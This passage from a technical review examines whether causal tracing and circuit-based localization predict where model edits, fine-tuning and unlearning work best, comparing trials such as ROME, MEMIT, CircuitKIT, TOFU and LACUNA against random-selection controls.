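Harder measures of success are therefore more informative. When the researchers scored ROME on paraphrases of the prompt, the edited layer alone explained only 27.9% of the variation in success. That left plenty of room for improvement, but adding the tracing effect raised the figure only to 30.3%. For fine-tuning of a single layer with a cap on weight changes, adding the tracing effect raised the explained share of variation in rewrite success from 75.6% to 75.8%.

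Other checks gave similar results. In GPT-2 XL, tracing added at most about 2 points. On zsRE, tracing alone explained 4.2% of the variation, compared with 79.5% for the layer. For 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a clear location should have helped most, tracing added 0.2 points. Correlations were also near zero when the researchers replaced causal tracing with a method that sets activations to zero and measures the loss.

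### Changing the editing task to resemble tracing

Causal tracing restores a true answer, while the standard edit inserts a false one, so the two may be too different to compare. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks to reduce the difference. In their example, GPT-J correctly outputs that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

- **Error Injection**, the standard task, makes the model answer "Sweden".
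- **Tracing Reversal** makes it give the answer it produces when noise corrupts the university's name.
- **Fact Erasure** makes "Spain" less likely.
- **Fact Amplification** makes "Spain" more likely.
- **Fact Forcing** makes the model answer "Spain" even though noise has corrupted the name.

The table shows the percentage of variation in rewrite scores explained by the layer alone, and then by the layer and the tracing effect together.

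| Method | Error Injection | Tracing Reversal | Fact Erasure | Fact Amplification | Fact Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6 → 75.8 | 6.7 → 6.7 | 64.3 → 64.6 | 38.3 → 39.3 | 69.7 → 72.4 |
| Fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5 → 77.7 | 75.1 → 75.2 | 69.8 → 70.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 | 63.4 → 66.6 |
| ROME | 94.7 → 94.8 | 29.4 → 31.0 | 85.7 → 85.8 | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.2 → 42.5 |
| MEMIT, five layers | 67.7 → 67.8 | 21.2 → 21.8 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 90.5 → 90.6 | 34.5 → 35.4 |

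The result for Fact Erasure is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help to remove it. Editing five layers, to match the five that tracing restores, also made little difference.

Tracing helped most in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points. The researchers attribute this to the noisy input. The other tasks vary the target answer and whether the edit raises or lowers its probability, and neither change produced a similar relation. The noise also makes the edit similar to restoring an activation in tracing, because both must supply an answer that the corrupted subject no longer provides. Even in Fact Forcing, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

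### Why an edit can work where tracing finds little

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, which need not be where a change to the weights can best alter the answer.

The layer that causal tracing identifies could differ from the layer where an edit works, because layers add their outputs to a shared residual stream. Suppose an output depends on the sum of what two layers add to the stream, and the first adds 3 while the second adds 0. Tracing would identify the first layer as the source, but a developer could raise the sum to 5 by adding 2 at either layer.

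The researchers suggest that an edit can override information in this way from an earlier or a later layer. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This would explain why editing early and middle layers works even for facts that tracing places elsewhere. They did not test this hypothesis directly, and they point out a difficulty with it. Later layers rely on suitable input from earlier ones, so a transformer's layers are not freely interchangeable. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 35), Hase recalled that swapping two adjacent layers in BERT reduced accuracy by about 2 or 3 points, while swapping the first and last reduced it by about 30.

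The interviewer, Daniel Filan, proposed a simpler reading, that a fact may have no single location. Hase agreed that the experiments had probably disproved the simple idea of localized facts and said researchers need to trace whole circuits instead. Some examples in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting edits, fit this reading. Causal tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16 for one prompt, but at layers 12 and 20 for two other wordings.

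*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes another way an edit can succeed in a layer that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Suppose an MLP activation has two entries. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the right answer, but the next matrix gives it zero weight. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0.

1. On one prompt the activation is (−1, 0), and on another it is (1, 0).
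2. Copying the whole second activation into the first run gives (1, 0), and the output doesn't change.
3. Copying only the part that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1) adds (1, 1) to the first activation, giving (0, 1).
4. The second entry is now 1, so the output changes, although neither prompt ever used that entry.

The researchers found this effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task of choosing between two names. Patching one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened that preference. They found similar directions for facts, and showed that in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to changing the activation along one direction. A ROME edit may therefore activate a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

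### Toxic text in GPT-2 XL

A similar mismatch appeared in a test on toxicity, which is a broader target than a single fact. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, collected 1,298 prompts that looked harmless but often led GPT-2 XL to write toxic text. They corrupted the most toxic phrase in each prompt and traced the effect on the first token of the toxic continuation. The effect was strongest in the first six MLP layers.

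They then used MEMIT to make the model answer with a fixed refusal, editing either the layers identified by causal tracing or random layers. They measured perplexity to check whether the edits damaged the model.

| Layers edited | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.2 |
| One traced layer | 56.2 | 88.6 |
| One random layer, average of five runs | 47.5 | 88.1 |
| Several traced layers | 53.4 | 105.6 |
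| Several random layers | 28.6 | 106.1 |

Editing random layers reduced toxicity more than editing traced layers, at almost the same perplexity. Part of this advantage came from incoherent text, which also contains fewer insults. Das and colleagues saw text degenerate after edits to random layers, and an automated judge rated the text more coherent after edits to traced layers.

Tracing was more useful when the edit deleted the toxic continuation instead of replacing it. This version of MEMIT lowers the probability of the toxic token without supplying a new answer. On 100 prompts, deletion in traced layers left 22.3% of outputs toxic, with a perplexity of 102.4. Deletion in random layers among the first 15 left 19.4% toxic, with a perplexity of 125.9. Editing the traced layers removed slightly less toxicity but did less damage to the model. This differs from the Fact Erasure result, but the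 sample was small and the measures were different. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicted success for each fact.

### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Researchers often reason in the other direction, treating a successful edit to the component they located as evidence that the behaviour was located there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how this can mislead, using attention heads and truthful answers in Alpaca-7B.

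The first experiment repeated Inference-Time Intervention, using probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 heads. On TruthfulQA, these heads did much better than 16 random sets of the same size. However, the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors it adds to them, so a head that is poor for probing will also tend to get a poor vector. This weakens what would, by the usual standard, be strong evidence that the chosen heads were special.

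To separate the two, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They used IPO, which raises the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, and a rank-one form of LoRA that changes the residual stream after a layer from r to

r + (a · o) W b

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W is the matrix that projects them into the residual stream. The trained vector b sets what the edit adds, and a determines how strongly the edit acts on each input. The edit is restricted to certain heads by setting the entries of b for all other heads to zero.

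Training edits in the probe-selected heads worked about as well as training them across all heads, measured by how truthful and informative the model's answers were. Random sets of heads often did just as well. The researchers then trained edits in 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five matched the result of training across all heads, and none of those five had high probing accuracy. Since several separate heads could each produce the behaviour, success at one was not evidence that the model represents truthfulness there.

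The edits were slightly less local than the number of edited heads suggests. The vector *a* can use the outputs of every head in the layer, so the strength of even a single-head edit could depend on the other heads. This may make random heads look more capable than they are alone.

The result also seems to conflict with the LoFiT experiments, in which selected heads clearly beat random ones on TruthfulQA. The difference may be partly due to how success was measured. Wang and Veitch found that the probe-selected heads kept a small advantage when the model ranked given answers to multiple-choice questions, but not when it wrote its own. A claim of localization needs at least a comparison with equally well-trained edits elsewhere in the model.

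### What carries over to other methods

Hase and colleagues' finding concerns differences between facts, so averaged tracing results could still be useful. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared layers chosen by averaged tracing with three random layers, using a revised version of ROME on zsRE. They also tested a gradient-based method. For each layer, it computes the dot product of the gradient for the old answer and the gradient for the new one. It picks the layer with the highest total over a sample of edits. The table shows target success in per cent.

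| Model | Random layers | Traced layer | Gradient-selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.4 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.8 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.0 | 85.8 | 95.4 |

Tracing clearly beat random choice in GPT-2 XL but barely did in LLaMA2-7B. The gradient method did best, perhaps because it measures how the answers respond to a layer's weights, which the edit will change. But in Gemma3-12B, the traced layer preserved unrelated facts better, at 94.2% compared with 77.4% for the gradient-selected layer.

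Datta and colleagues also searched for the best layer for each fact by trying every layer. On zsRE in GPT-2 XL, using the best single layer for the whole test set reached 99.9% target success, compared with 100% when each fact had its own best layer. A developer could therefore test each layer on a small sample of edits and use the best one for all edits. The difference was larger for long biographical texts, at 82.6% with a single layer and 89.0% with individually chosen layers.

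Even averaged tracing predicts editing success better in some models than in others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tests models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. In LLaDA, the ranking of layers by tracing closely matched their ranking by editing success, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in many later layers. Two other ways of locating facts, gradient attribution and disabling MLPs, agreed closely with tracing in both models. The mismatch in Dream is therefore unlikely to result from faulty tracing, and it supports the view that the layers most important for recall can differ from those where edits work best.

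Editing papers still use causal tracing to justify their choice of layers. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select six neighbouring layers in each model. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) edits different layers for different forms of a rule. In GPT-J, tracing effects for formulas and verbal descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and those for specific instances peaked in layers 13 to 15. Tracing may be a sensible starting point, but it can't show on its own that those layers are the best ones to edit.

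In a direct comparison, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit from using tracing to choose which layers to edit. In Gemma3, compared with always editing the last three layers, this raised one measure of fine-grained generalization from 70.9 to 75.0 but lowered the matching measure of locality from 19.8 to 17.4. The basic measures changed by less than half a point.

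The choice of layer can also matter for side effects when it hardly matters for success. Hase and colleagues checked whether edits changed what else the model wrote about the same subject. Edits to later layers generally changed less of this other text, although edits to earlier layers were more successful at making the intended change. A developer therefore can't choose a layer from the success rate alone.

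Most of this evidence comes from single edits that overwrite a short factual answer, and Hase and colleagues used models of at most 6 billion parameters. It gives good reason to doubt that a causal map of recall will show where to make such an edit. It is much weaker evidence about training over many steps, removing a whole body of knowledge or changing a behaviour, where the update may need to affect a mechanism shared by many inputs. Work on unlearning, for example, suggests that locating the mechanism that looks up facts can help even when tracing the answer does not.

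## Trials that compare causal selection with random selection and full training

In LoFiT's test of head selection, using the selected heads scored 4 points higher on average than using an equal number of random heads. Trials from 2025 and 2026 extend this kind of matched-budget comparison to other models and tasks, but some of the best results for causal selection come from trials with no random control.

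### Yes/no questions with 30% of the weights

Seth and colleagues used their CircuitKIT library to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. They ranked the model's components and trained only the top 30%. For comparison, they trained a random 30% of the components and the whole model in separate runs. Every run used the same 500 examples, the same learning rate and three passes through the data.

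The table shows accuracy on 300 test questions and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity was 11.05 before training. IBCircuit learns a mask that preserves the behaviour with few active components. Taylor importance, which is not a circuit method, uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would rise if a component were removed. Some control values repeat because several rankings shared control runs.

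| Ranking method | Accuracy: selected, random, full (%) | Perplexity: selected, random, full |
|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7, 66.7, 67.7 | 12.1, 11.7, 14.2 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 67.0, 66.3, 66.3 | 12.0, 13.9, 20.6 |
| Attribution patching | 65.3, 65.7, 68.3 | 14.1, 13.8, 22.0 |
| Taylor importance | 69.0, 66.3, 66.3 | 11.6, 13.9, 20.6 |

The largest advantage over random selection was 3 percentage points, or nine questions out of 300. Across eight ranking methods and two models, random selection scored 0.1 percentage points higher on average.

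Perplexity rose to between 12.0 and 14.1 with the three circuit-based selections, between 11.7 and 13.9 with random ones, and between 14.2 and 22.0 with full training. All three approaches reached similar accuracy, so the smaller rise in the restricted models wasn't due to their learning less. Freezing 70% of the model protected its general language ability, and choosing what to freeze at random worked about as well as choosing it causally.

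The trial used only one random seed, and its average over 16 comparisons includes at least one ranking that isn't causal. A lower learning rate might have reduced the damage from full training. In the second model, Gemma-3-4B, full training on 500 examples was unstable, so the evidence that restricting training helps comes mainly from Llama.

BoolQ may also have been too easy a task. Before training, the Llama model scored 41.3% with the prompts used in this trial but 75.5% on the standard version of the benchmark. Training may therefore have mostly taught it to answer in the expected format, which many parts of the model could probably learn.

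The rankings still carried some information, however. When Seth and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 30% of components instead of training the highest-ranked, the model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy with IBCircuit's ranking and 51.9% with a random one. The ranking from attribution patching with averaged gradients, their recommended default, preserved only 57.1%. Removing a component the model needs harms the model immediately, whereas a frozen component keeps working as before.

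### A much smaller budget in Swahili

Even a random 30% of the model probably includes many useful components. The selection method had more chance to affect the results in the MechSparse trial by Ha Xuan and colleagues, because the main experiment trained adapters equal to only 0.25% of Ministral-8B, or about 15 million weights.

The task was to find the names in Swahili sentences and list them in JSON with each name's type and start and end positions. For patching, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed in a name or its type. They also gave extra credit to pairs of components in the same layer that together restored the right answer.

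The table shows the average F1 score across three training runs, the standard deviation between runs and the time each selection took. F1 measures performance by combining the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

| How the components were chosen | F1 | Selection time |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 0.539 ± 0.004 | 19 seconds |
| Patching | 0.511 ± 0.003 | about 1.7 GPU-hours |
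| Weight size | 0.496 ± 0.057 | 11 seconds |
| Random | 0.433 ± 0.034 | none |
| Gradient size | 0.338 ± 0.045 | a short training pass |

Patching beat random selection by 0.079 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.107) but lost to selection by activation size by 0.028 (0.007 to 0.048). These intervals may be too narrow because they reflect variation between test examples better than variation between training runs. Even so, the results are good evidence that location mattered here, and that measuring activation size, which is much quicker than patching, found better locations.

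According to Ha Xuan and colleagues, selecting components by activation size beat patching because the task requires both identifying the right names and producing brackets, field names and type labels in a fixed format. Patching finds components whose output changes when a name changes. It can miss components that produce the fixed parts, because those parts are the same in both prompts. These components are active on every example, so selecting by activation size tends to find them.

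Some of the evidence fits this account. Selection by activation size took 65% of its components from the last third of the layers, compared with 46% for patching, and the two methods shared only about 16% of their attention heads. Patching also scored slightly higher at finding the exact position of names (0.208 compared with 0.202), but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The position score is also hard to compare with the main score, which should be stricter because it checks the type as well, yet is more than twice as high.

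The advantage over random selection did not reappear in two further tests with four times the budget. In extraction, random selection scored 0.600 and patching 0.583. In translation from English to Swahili, all four methods scored between 11.0 and 11.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, and none of the differences was reliable. All the models translated so poorly that the test may not have been able to show a difference. Both tests used a single training run, and the extraction test also had a looser prompt.

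Unstable patching scores are unlikely to explain these results. When the researchers repeated the scoring with another seed, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.999, although the exact heads near the cut-off changed. The trial did not include full fine-tuning or tests on unrelated tasks.

### Where selected components did better

Causal selection has its largest advantage over random selection in image classifiers. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* uses vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like tokens. The main model, ViT-B/16, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks.

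Before training, the model has no output for the new classes, so there is no existing behaviour to trace. The researchers temporarily attached a random, untrained readout to the model and compared each image with a copy with shuffled patches. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each component's change in activation affected the readout. They divided each score by the component's number of weights, selected at least one head in every layer, and used the rest of the budget for the highest-scoring components. The selection used only 32 images.

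On part of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fine-tuning the causally selected components gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for randomly selected components with the same number of weights. Starting the readout near zero raised these accuracies to 90.4% and 79.8%, widening the gap from 6.9 to 10.6 points. Accuracy varied by less than a point between seeds, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

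Training the selected components also gave better results in other comparisons. On bird photographs, training the selected 5% of another vision transformer for five passes gave 79.1% accuracy, while training the other 95% gave 77.4%. Across six tasks, when each method trained about 15% of the model, attribution beat two methods that use gradients to choose weights by 1.5 to 4.1 points. Full fine-tuning with a retuned learning rate scored 0.7 points lower than training the selected components after 10 passes and 2.4 points lower after 35.

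Causal attribution may not explain all of the lead over random selection. The paper describes the random control as matched in the number of weights, so the rules about component size and coverage of every layer may account for part of it. The selection also depended on the random readout. Sets selected using two different readouts overlapped by only 26 to 38%, compared with 10 to 16% expected by chance, yet averaging the scores from ten readouts changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Many different selections therefore seem to work about equally well, and the researchers don't claim that theirs is a causal explanation of the model.

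A language-model trial also found some benefit from placement. Nur’aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms are Transferable*, first trained all of Qwen2.5-0.5B to classify sentiment from 50 Indonesian examples. They then scored each attention head by separating its output into an average part and the deviation from that average, and following the deviation through the model:

score = effect on the correct label − average effect on the other labels

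In the second stage they trained only the highest-scoring heads and the model's normalization weights. When they continued training in Indonesian, training randomly chosen heads worked better than full fine-tuning, and training the selected heads worked better still. It seems to have helped both to train only some of the heads and to choose them by score.

They then moved the model to Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau, four other languages of Indonesia. They left random heads out of these plots to keep them readable, but compared the selected heads with an equal number whose scores were closest to zero. The table gives accuracy after 100 examples, averaged over the four languages. Full fine-tuning averaged 46.7%.

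| Heads trained | Selected heads (%) | Near-zero heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53.6 | 51.3 |
| 12 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| 18 | 56.6 | 56.8 |

Training only heads with almost no measured relevance still beat full fine-tuning by 5 to 10 points. Choosing relevant heads added another 2 or 3 points when fewer than 18 heads were trained, but nothing with 18. The normalization weights may explain part of the success of both versions, since they are spread throughout the model and were trained in both.

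The method also needs a model that can already do the task. On a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers needed 250 English examples in the first stage, because 50 were too few for the later training to work reliably.

### Less forgetting than full fine-tuning

Nur'aini and colleagues also report that training only some heads greatly reduced forgetting. The model classified 75.7% of Indonesian test examples correctly before it learned a second language. Full fine-tuning on that language lowered its Indonesian accuracy to between 34.1% and 45.1%, while training only some heads kept it between 75.6% and 77.1%.

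This comparison can't show that the choice of heads prevented forgetting, because each result is the better of two scores, one from training the selected heads and one from training the near-zero heads. The full fine-tuning results are also suspiciously poor. A model trained directly on 100 Minangkabau examples scored 76.7% on Indonesian, but a model trained first on Indonesian examples and then on Minangkabau scored only 38.0%. Forgetting the Indonesian examples would not by itself explain this gap, since the first model never trained on them. Continued full training was probably unstable, and a better-tuned version might have forgotten much less.

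The image trial also leaves open whether the selected components preserved earlier abilities better than random ones would have. The original model recognized 80.7% of images in ImageNet, the large collection used to test those abilities. After training on new tasks, its ImageNet accuracy fell by an average of 49.5 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 3.3 points when only the selected components were trained. A gradient-based method that changed only 0.3% of the weights lost 1.4 points. The researchers did not report the loss with random components, so most or all of the protection could come from restricting the update rather than from the choice of components.

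### Gains in mathematics without a random control

Circuit amplification tries to improve mathematical reasoning by locating both the mistake and the components that could prevent it. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, used school word problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of the same problem. Their method has three steps:

1. Generate a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Add the tokens of one solution to the prompt one at a time, letting the model finish from each point, until a single token changes whether its final answer is right.
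2. Learn a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons. Doubling the output of the selected components should make the model favour the better token, while a penalty keeps the selection small.
3. Train only those components to prefer the better token, for up to 50 steps.

In one solution, the model had written that six girls were absent, followed by the word "but". Continuing with "the" led to the right answer, while continuing with "no" led to a wrong one. The training example contains the text up to that point and the two possible next words.

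The researchers also ran the third step without the mask, so training could change every component. The table shows the gain in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three seeds for the two versions of their method.

| Model | Components selected (%) | Gain, selected components | Gain, no mask | Gain, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
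| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

Training well under 2% of the components produced nearly the same gain as training without a mask. This shows that the update can be very small, but without a random mask of the same size for comparison, it doesn't show that the update has to be in these components. The comparison with LoRA doesn't show this either, because LoRA was trained on ordinary training problems instead of the pairs of tokens, so it differed in its data as well as in the weights it trained.

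The mask was not needed to avoid side effects in these runs, since neither version lost more than 0.6 points on tests of general knowledge and truthfulness. The mask appeared to help when the researchers used a simpler method that treated the first token that differed between the two solutions as the decisive one. With that method, Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA without the mask and 0.4 with it. A random mask might have given the same protection.

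Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, approached the problem from the other end. They first trained LoRA adapters in every layer of Gemma-3-4B on 3,865 number theory problems, then decided which layers should keep the change. Their evidence came from the features of sparse autoencoders. For each feature they calculated

specificity = average activation on number theory ÷ average activation on other subjects

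A feature that averages 0.8 on number theory and 0.1 elsewhere has a specificity of 8. They scored each layer by its most specific feature and kept the 14 of 34 layers with scores of at least 4. In those layers the new weights are

W_new = W + α · ΔW

where ΔW is the change that LoRA learned and α sets its strength. The other layers return to their original weights.

This raised number theory accuracy from 29.6% to 39.4%, while using the change in every layer gave only 30.0%. Accuracy improved significantly in five of seven mathematical subjects and fell in none. The researchers did not test abilities outside mathematics.

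The choice of layers seems to have mattered, although it was based on correlational evidence rather than causal analysis. Removing the change from layers 30 to 32 preserved nearly all of the gain, while removing it from layers 14, 15 and 24 eliminated most of the gain, though both versions left 11 layers changed. A hand-picked block of 11 middle layers did reasonably well and improved three subjects significantly. Lei and colleagues did not compare their selection with random sets of layers, which would have shown how unusual that selection was.

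They also used the autoencoder more precisely, keeping only the part of ΔW along the number theory features. This gave 33.9% accuracy at best, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The projection kept only about 2 to 3.5% of ΔW's size, and a dictionary with 16 times as many features did not help.

Lei and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the features, which describe patterns in activations, and ΔW, which describes a change in the weights that compute them. That may be right, but the small size of the projected change is enough to explain much of the result. The best version multiplied the projected change by 0.70, so it applied only about 1.5% of the original change. An update that small might have had little effect in any direction.

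### Why the trials disagree

The trials differ in how much of the model they trained and whether they included a random control. For those that did, the table gives the difference from random selection.

| Trial | Share trained | Seeds | Selected minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth and colleagues, yes/no questions | 30% | 1 | −0.1 points on average |
| Ha Xuan and colleagues, extraction | 0.25% | 3 | +0.079 F1 |
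| The same, larger budget | 1% | 1 | −0.017 F1 |
| The same, translation | 1% | 1 | +0.13 BLEU |
| *Adaptation Circuits*, photographs | 8–19% in its main tests | Several | +6.9 to +10.6 points |
| Nur’aini and colleagues, Indonesian | 0.23–0.66% | 4 | Positive |
| Prakash and colleagues, word problems | 0.17–1.59% of components | 3 | No random control |
| Lei and colleagues, number theory | Changes kept in 14 of 34 layers | 1 | No random control |

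Budget size explains part of the disagreement. In extraction, patching beat random selection with the smaller budget but not with the larger one. In transfer to other languages, relevant heads lost their advantage over near-zero heads when the number of heads rose to 18. A larger random selection is more likely to include enough useful components by chance. But the image trial found a large advantage with a fairly large budget, and *Navigating by Old Maps* found that causal selection began to beat random selection only when more components were chosen.

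The tasks also differ in what the model has to learn. If the model mainly learned a way of answering from BoolQ, many parts of it may have been suitable for learning this. The image classifiers had to connect existing features to new classes, and random selection did much worse at this. Patching is especially disadvantaged when its prompts cover only part of the task, as in the extraction trial, where the prompt pairs tested names but the score also depended on the format.

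Selecting by gradient size, which seems a natural way to find where training will help, did worse than random selection in Swahili, and the gradient methods did worse than attribution on images. Results from one task are therefore a poor basis for choosing a selection method for another.

Random selections varied by 0.034 F1 between seeds in the smaller extraction trial, so a single run in which random selection led by 0.017 is weak evidence of a reversal. The average for yes/no questions combines 16 comparisons, so it is more informative than any one of them, but the comparisons were not independent because they shared controls. The advantages in Swahili extraction and image classification are large compared with the variation between repeated runs. They are better evidence that placement can matter than the null results are that it never does.

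There is much less evidence about damage to unrelated abilities. In these trials, only Seth and colleagues measured an unrelated ability after both causal and random selection, and they found no consistent difference. The much larger reductions in forgetting all come from comparisons with full fine-tuning.

When causal selection fails to beat random selection, researchers may have selected the wrong components, or training the right components may work no better than training random ones. These trials can't distinguish between the two explanations because nobody knew in advance which components the task depended on.

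## Experiments in which the location of the knowledge is known

Researchers can distinguish between these two explanations by choosing where a model stores new facts. They train the facts into a chosen set of weights while freezing the rest, then test whether a later update works better on those weights than on others.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking one localization method against another is circular, because two methods can agree without either having found the right place. It also notes that attribution methods tend to pick the same neurons for many different memorized passages, which makes their output too unspecific to serve as ground truth.

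Most experiments with planted knowledge test unlearning, which has a clear standard of success. After unlearning, the model should behave as if it had never been trained on the data.

### Objectives for unlearning

Unlearning usually involves two sets of examples, a forget set and a retain set. The simplest objective, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It minimizes log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. This logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing after the answer has gone. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe gradient ascent as sensitive to its settings and liable to damage the model. Gradient difference limits the damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

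loss = log π(forget answer) − λ · log π(retain answer)

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO, which slows down as the model forgets. It borrows the form of DPO but uses only the worse answer from each pair:

loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log r), where r = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here π_ref is the probability under the original model, σ is the sigmoid function and β controls how quickly the push fades. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient of log π(y | x), as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

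2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. With β = 0.5, the factor is down to 0.18 when an answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value.

SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), removes the original model from the formula and adjusts for the answer's length, |y|:

loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−(β/|y|) · log π(y | x) − δ)

The margin δ is a constant. NPO initially gives every answer the same factor, while SimNPO gives a larger factor to answers to which the model assigns a high probability. *Simplicity Prevails* found that SimNPO also resisted relearning better than NPO.

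### Invented authors in chosen value vectors

The standard test data come from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Since these authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning, and researchers can train a comparison model on data that omits some of them. None of the unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried was effective.

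Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used a tenth of TOFU as the forget set. They first tested three existing ways of choosing where to unlearn, each of which ranks value vectors (the columns of an MLP's second matrix). The Activations method ranks them by how strongly they contribute to the output, while MemFlex and WAGLE use gradients to find weights that affect the forget set without affecting the retain set too much. The researchers trained the top 10% with NPO and compared this with training a random 10%.

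They measured memory by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must be given to complete the rest. If it must be given the first four tokens of a ten-token answer, the extraction strength is 0.6. They then blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in 20 steps and plotted retention against forgetting. The area under this curve summarizes the whole trade-off, so the result doesn't depend on when training stopped.

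The second measure is TOFU's forget quality, which compares the model with one that was never trained on the forget set. Lee and colleagues measured it when the model had lost 5% of its general performance. Higher is better for both measures, so −14 is better than −16.

| Value vectors trained | Area, Llama-3.1-8B | Area, OLMo2-7B | Forget quality, Llama | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
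| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 | −14.87 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.84 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −15.97 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.61 | −15.17 |

Random selection did best in every column. MemFlex and WAGLE originally selected units other than value vectors, so the test might have put them at a disadvantage. But WAGLE in its original form, which selects individual weights, still scored 0.532, compared with 0.536 for random weights. None of the three methods uses activation patching, so these results don't directly test causal selection.

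The next experiment made the choice of localization method irrelevant by planting the facts:

1. Train the whole model on the retain set alone.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random and train the forget set into them, with everything else frozen.
3. Unlearn the forget set by training either those same vectors or an equal number of other random ones.

The table shows the area under the trade-off curve, averaged over five seeds. WGA is gradient ascent with more weight on tokens the model predicts confidently, DPO teaches the model to prefer "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's hidden states in a random direction.

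| Objective | Llama: planted vectors, others | OLMo: planted vectors, others |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593, 0.586 | 0.605, 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619, 0.625 | 0.639, 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492, 0.497 | 0.568, 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502, 0.506 | 0.439, 0.437 |

Unlearning in the right place was better in four cases and worse in four. All p-values were above 0.3, including those for forget quality. High p-values from five seeds can't prove that two locations are equivalent, but the averages here never differ by more than 0.007. A second dataset, of invented personal records, gave 0.482 for the planted vectors and 0.473 for the others (p = 0.44).

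Lee and colleagues also considered whether the objectives were too indirect, since they act only through the model's final answers or one layer's hidden states. To test this, they trained the MLP outputs at each layer to match those of the model that had seen only the retain set. The other value vectors could reproduce these outputs about as well as the planted ones.

The additive structure that might explain why edits succeed in unexpected layers could also explain this. Training can make another vector cancel what a planted vector adds, which gives the same output as removing the planted vector.

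The experiment isolates the choice of location well, but it doesn't test whether restricting an update helps, because it has no run in which unlearning could change the whole model. The facts may also be stored differently from facts learned in ordinary training. A fact that another vector cancels out is still in the model, which Ren and colleagues call suppression rather than removal. Lee and colleagues did not retrain their models to see whether the facts came back.

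### LACUNA: personal data in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted knowledge in individual weights instead of whole vectors. They continued pretraining two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion parameters) on ordinary text mixed with text and questions about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, scattered at random through the model. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the eligible weights, the models did not memorize enough.

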